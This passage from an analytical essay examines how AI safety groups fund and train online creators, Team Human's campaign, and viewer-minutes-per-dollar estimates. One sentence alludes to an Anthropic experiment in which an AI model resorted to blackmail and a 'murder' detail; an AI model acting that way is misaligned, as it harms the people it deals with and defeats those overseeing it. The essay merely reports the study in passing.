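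So far, the division is mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much to trust its makers. In the October poll, majorities in every party said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. AI risk is therefore much less partisan than climate change, but probably more partisan than it was in 2025.

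This may put scientists at a disadvantage, because the Wisconsin researchers found that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Hinton could therefore be more persuasive to Democrats than to Republicans, even if he never mentioned Trump. Company heads have a different problem, since seeming to share an audience's politics evidently doesn't always make them persuasive. California Political Review's *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll in which voters across the spectrum assumed that most top technology executives are conservative. Yet in the July focus groups, conservatives were the ones Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince.

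### An experiment that would settle it

The 2023 extinction statement would make a good text for the missing experiment. Hinton, Amodei, Altman and Yudkowsky all signed it, so researchers could credit the same 22 words to any of them without deceiving participants. They could ask Coxon, a senator from each party and a well-known pastor to endorse it too. Each participant would see the statement with one of these eight names or with no name. A second text, about jobs or children, would show whether the best speaker for one message is also the best for another.

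The effects are likely to be small, so the sample would have to be large. Suppose that half of the people who see no name support a ban on superintelligence, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a speaker who raises this by five percentage points. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people they need in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

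With nine groups, that is about 14,000 people for one text. Detecting a rise of three points would take about 39,000 people, and comparing Republicans with Democrats would take even more. This is expensive but not unrealistic, since Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their experiments on headlines.

Researchers should measure whether people believe in the danger separately from how they rank it against other issues, because Americans already worry about AI without making it a priority. They could also offer participants a real petition, as Social Change Lab did, and question everyone again a month later to see whether any effects lasted. To test for a radical flank effect, they could first show some participants a news report about either a peaceful protest or the attack on Altman's home, then ask everyone about a moderate group such as the Center for AI Safety.

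People normally choose which warnings to read, but an experiment that makes everyone read the text removes that choice. Some participants should therefore see a page of headlines, with the speakers' names assigned at random, and choose what to open. An unknown professor might persuade those who read the warning as well as Hinton does, but get hardly anyone to open it.

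## Whether public voices can be trained or paid for

People who make videos for a living know how to get strangers to click, a skill few AI researchers have. Since 2025 several AI safety organisations have tried to use that skill. They train creators (people who make videos, podcasts or posts for their own online audience), pay established ones to cover the subject, or ask them to support a campaign without pay.

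### Training new creators

The Frame Fellowship picked 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026. It gave them money, a studio and advice from people such as Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Some fellows had previously covered romance novels or climate change. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 60% of the fellows' output during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society. Automation at work counted, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born TikTok creator whose audience is about 70% women, posts about AI mainly in connection with jobs.

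By Frame's own count, the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Many at least doubled their audiences, though some had started with small ones. Six in ten got further funding or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which is good evidence of demand within the field but weak evidence of demand among the public.

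The second cohort, of 14 people, started a ten-week programme in September. It included a two-time winner at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, a former CNBC correspondent and the founder of a business video company with over a million subscribers. Another member had trained hundreds of spokespeople for the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign. Their experience will probably help them make better videos than beginners, but it will also make it harder to credit the fellowship if they succeed.

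Plz Don't Kill Us, a residency in July 2026, took nearly 60 people, many of them beginners. They lived rent-free for a month at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley where the rationalist community often meets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, residents had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. The organisers were the writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven. They put an obscene question on the application form to deter people who shock easily.

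Most residents' videos did not spread widely. One by Avisha NessAiver, an already experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views, nearly as many as all of Frame's output. It corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, but it also weakened the kind of environmental complaint that had moved people most in Social Change Lab's trial. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers for hair, makeup and fashion, came closer to what the organisers wanted when she posted about the Hugging Face break-in.

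A single video can draw more views than months of other people's work, so a programme's average views are a poor guide to how its next cohort will do. Funders might do better to spend a little on many people, then more on the few who find an audience. The residency came close to doing the first part, but its organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer wrote about it.

### The Center for AI Safety's campaigns

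The Center for AI Safety, which had once hired the podcaster John Sherman as its spokesman, turned to people with much bigger audiences in the autumn of 2026. On October 3 it backed the launch of Team Human, a campaign in which creators ask their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an edition of the center's newsletter, more than 60 creators joined, and many published videos explaining why.

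The YouTube creators brought together by Team Human have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this total counts some people more than once, and that subscribers have not endorsed anything by following a channel. Five channels account for about half of the total, according to the subscriber counts in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83 million.

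The campaign wants governments to track specialised AI chips, restrict when and how companies build new systems, and set up an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. Like the celebrities who signed earlier statements, the creators who joined signed the same text for quite different reasons. The channel Joseph's Machines cites the July break-in, Lindsay Nikole cites the environment and the loss of critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos cites misinformation. But the campaign's demands are much closer to what the AI safety side wants than a video about job losses would be.

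The Center also ran a songwriting contest with HiiiWAV, a creative technology group in Oakland, and offered $25,000 in prizes. The first prize of $15,000 went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. By the Center's description, only the third-placed song, which won $3,000, was about building something that humans can no longer control. In the same week as the final, the Center co-hosted a private retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and entertainment executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a similar effort, a $250,000 grant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

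### Building an audience or renting one

ControlAI's viewing figures are strong evidence for using somebody else's channel. All the videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, each about 200 times the total for its own channel.

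An advocacy group's channel is easy to beat, though. Drew Spartz, one of Team Human's founders, had spent about $200,000 on his AI channel, Species, by September 2025, including a year of his own time. By April 2026 it had more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", a detail from the same Anthropic experiment. It then reached 10 million views. He could retitle a later video in the same way, whereas a sponsor has to pay again. But the new title also shows how seeking viewers can lead a creator to pick the most lurid detail in a research paper, as Vaughan warned in the fidelity model.

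Sponsorship also gives a group access to a host's audience, but the host may not share its views. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow but did not gain a spokesman in Hank Green, who made the deal. He told reporters that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to hear a range of views, and had also interviewed Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without sponsorship.

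The Future of Life Institute pays creators to develop their own projects. It had funded 30 by April 2026, through an accelerator that planned to spend $100,000 a month. If a channel keeps growing after the grant ends, this approach could combine the advantages of building an audience and paying for access to an existing one. However, some of the creators who work with the field mostly post about other things.

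### What a dollar buys

Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised a planned fellowship for creators by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewers' attention. The figure seems to come from a study that Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published in September 2025. Chen said in its introduction that he might run a creator fellowship at Mox, and he later co-founded Frame. So the people measuring creators' value were also interested in funding them, though they published their spreadsheet and asked for corrections.

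In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share that people watched, then divided the result by the channel's cost. Where creators did not send their own data, he assumed viewers watched a third of each video. He counted unpaid work as a cost and deducted any income from advertising and sponsors.

Readers of the study tried the method on other films in the forum discussion, *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views and won a $20,000 prize, which one reader used as a stand-in for its cost:

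$$\frac{507{,}000 \times 27 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\$20{,}000} \approx 228 \text{ viewer-minutes per dollar}$$

The number of minutes watched per dollar depends heavily on which costs are counted. Abramovitch first credited Robert Miles with 31.6 million minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, and that his videos for another channel, Computerphile, brought his total to nearly 144 million minutes. Those corrections would raise the figure to 479 minutes per dollar. But the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work, and counting that work lowers the figure to 144.

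The same calculation can be applied to sponsorship. Spartz told the study's readers that a creator might charge $30,000–70,000 to sponsor a long video with a million views. If the whole video is about AI, lasts ten minutes and holds viewers for a third of that time, the sponsor gets 48–111 minutes of viewing per dollar. If the sponsor gets only a one-minute message, it gets at most 14–33 minutes per dollar.

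| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 |
| Sponsoring a ten-minute video about AI | 48–111 |
| AI safety videos, Mox's figure | 120 |
| Robert Miles, depending on costs and videos counted | 32–479 |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 |

Videos look much cheaper than advertising, and probably still would after most of the corrections. The advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement. More importantly, the study looked at channels that still exist. Anyone who funds beginners also pays for channels that nobody watches, and one reader noted that an estimate for the whole approach would have to include those failures.

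Abramovitch then adjusted the minutes for quality, using three factors:

$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{minutes watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

$Q_a$ is the importance of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and an audience of only the US president might score a billion. $Q_f$ is how well a minute gets an important message across, compared with a minute of Miles's videos. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Someone who mainly wants viewers to work in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause. After these adjustments, good channels came out at 150–300 minutes per dollar.

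The adjustments are large enough to outweigh the measurements. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12, partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety video makers and nearly everyone thought of Miles first. He met most of them at Mox or at a regular social evening. Michaël Trazzi, who runs a podcast and a TikTok account about AI, objected that his YouTube channel had received an overall score of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, although one of its most popular videos is an interview with Miles. He also showed that Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok minutes roughly tenfold. Anyone can enter their own values in the spreadsheet, but the resulting ranking mostly reflects those values.

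### Why minutes watched are not minds changed

One reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out, a number that is worthless if people don't sleep under the nets. Likewise, someone who watches half an hour about superintelligence may only be amused, may remain unconvinced, or may have been convinced already. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training films, added that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs.

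The method also gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same weight as the first. Another reader, Michael Dickens, thought the first was worth far more, and re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips, which had done badly in the original ranking, came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for the next best channel. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute clip. Both could be right, since a clip might introduce someone to a subject that a podcast later persuades them to care about.

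In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed counting the actions viewers take. His example was a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that urged people to email their representatives using a tool built by ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views but led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A far more polished collaboration between ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but ControlAI staff told him it produced many fewer emails. Trazzi attributes the difference to the first video's relentless focus on sending the email. The small channel's viewers may also have been more committed to begin with.

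At the going rate Spartz gave, each email would have cost $1.20–2.80 from the small channel and at least $21–49 from the large one. The large channel would probably have looked better if measured by minutes watched. Emails also don't necessarily lead to laws, and a video that prompts few of them might still make a million people slightly more receptive to the next video.

The Existential Risk Observatory has come closer to measuring belief. It surveyed people before and after they read articles or watched videos, and found that on average 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did when asked again later. Its estimate that its work had persuaded 1.8 million people came mostly from applying that rate to newspapers' circulation. The 22% is useful, but the 1.8 million is much less secure because survey participants are given the article to read, while most of a newspaper's readers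 skip it. The group's founder accepted that its audience figures might be somewhat high.

### Sponsorship, authenticity and the converted

Viewers may not know who has funded a creator. Team Human says its creators received nothing for signing, but the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, and Diario TI reports that creators must label these. Because each label covers only one video, someone watching an unsponsored video six months later wouldn't learn from it that the same creator once took the Center's money, or spent a month in free housing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped to fund. A permanent list of past funders on each creator's page would fix most of this with little effort.

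Opponents call the effort fake. When applications for the Plz Don't Kill Us residency opened, Marc Andreessen described AI doomerism as a "lifestyle grift" funded by "unaccountable dark money", although his own firm had just run an eight-week bootcamp for content creators. One resident agreed that the residency fitted the technical definition of astroturfing. Another said artists have always needed resources and still succeed only if people connect with them. That is a good defence of paying for art but a weaker one of paying for political advocacy, because a lawmaker wants to know whether a hundred videos about AI risk reflect the worries of a hundred people or of one funder. Critics will not be reassured that one of the organisers told Transformer they valued links with successful creators because "if we ever need to call on them, then we can".

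Paying creators to cover AI safety can also weaken the appeal that made them worth paying. Tyler Alterman, a resident who used to work in effective altruism, said a pop star who suddenly took up AI safety would alienate her fans, and that many effective altruists had turned themselves into "cause robots". The residency responded by telling people they did not have to post about AI at all. Fernandez said he would even encourage videos arguing against existential risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the residents' videos and did not see one. Nobody had to forbid such videos, because the residents admired their hosts and lived with them for a month, which gave them reasons to agree. Frame's 60% rule is more restrictive, but it at least makes the sponsor's expectations clear to everyone.

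CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the organisers, thought that without a moral argument, such as the greed of billionaires for the left or the threat to families for the right, the residency would only reach people who already agreed with its founders. Trazzi has a similar impression of YouTube, that people who follow one AI safety channel tend to follow the others. If so, adding up the channels' views counts the same people many times.

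Team Human is the best answer so far to the problem of reaching new people, because people subscribe to Mark Rober for engineering stunts, not for warnings about AI. Oganah's viewers probably wouldn't have come across the field's arguments elsewhere either. But reaching people through a creator they trust only works if she can explain the subject in her own way, and sponsors may have to accept that she will talk about jobs.

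### Whether anyone calls on them

No graduate of these programmes appears to have become a person whom news programmes or lawmakers routinely call about AI. The press has covered fellows mostly in articles about the fellowships. The lawmakers who wanted answers in September 2026 went to Nate Soares, as Zvi describes. Frame's first cohort finished only in March, so it is still early. But Goodell's visible scientists had a credible reputation in their field as well as a gift for publicity, and eight weeks in a studio can't give fellows that reputation.

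Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research is closer to what the field is looking for. He appeared with Sanders in a viral video and features prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risk for a general audience. He spoke at Frame's closing event but was not a fellow. He worked on security at Anthropic before founding Palisade, and learned to talk to the public by telling strangers in bars, airports and taxis what worried him. He found that terms like "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, while "I think we might all die" started a conversation. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that anyone who wants new guests for news programmes should train researchers to speak, and leave creators to reach people who don't watch the news.

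Frame could test its contribution by comparing its fellows with applicants it nearly accepted. It had hundreds of applicants for the 14 places in its second cohort, so next time it could draw up a shortlist of equally good candidates and pick fellows from it at random. A year later it could compare the two groups on how many still covered AI without funding from the field, how much of their audience was new to the subject, and how often journalists or legislative staff had contacted them. One cohort is small enough that it would show only a very large effect, so Frame would have to pool results from several.

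Sponsors could learn faster. ControlAI could give each creator a separate link and publish the price, views and number of emails for every deal. It could also pay for a survey in which a random half of the participants watch the sponsored video and everyone answers the same questions again a month later. Team Human already asks American supporters for a ZIP code so that it can send each signature to the right representative. It could therefore publish how many people signed in each district and which creator sent them. A member of Congress would learn far more from those figures than from a total of 300 million subscribers.
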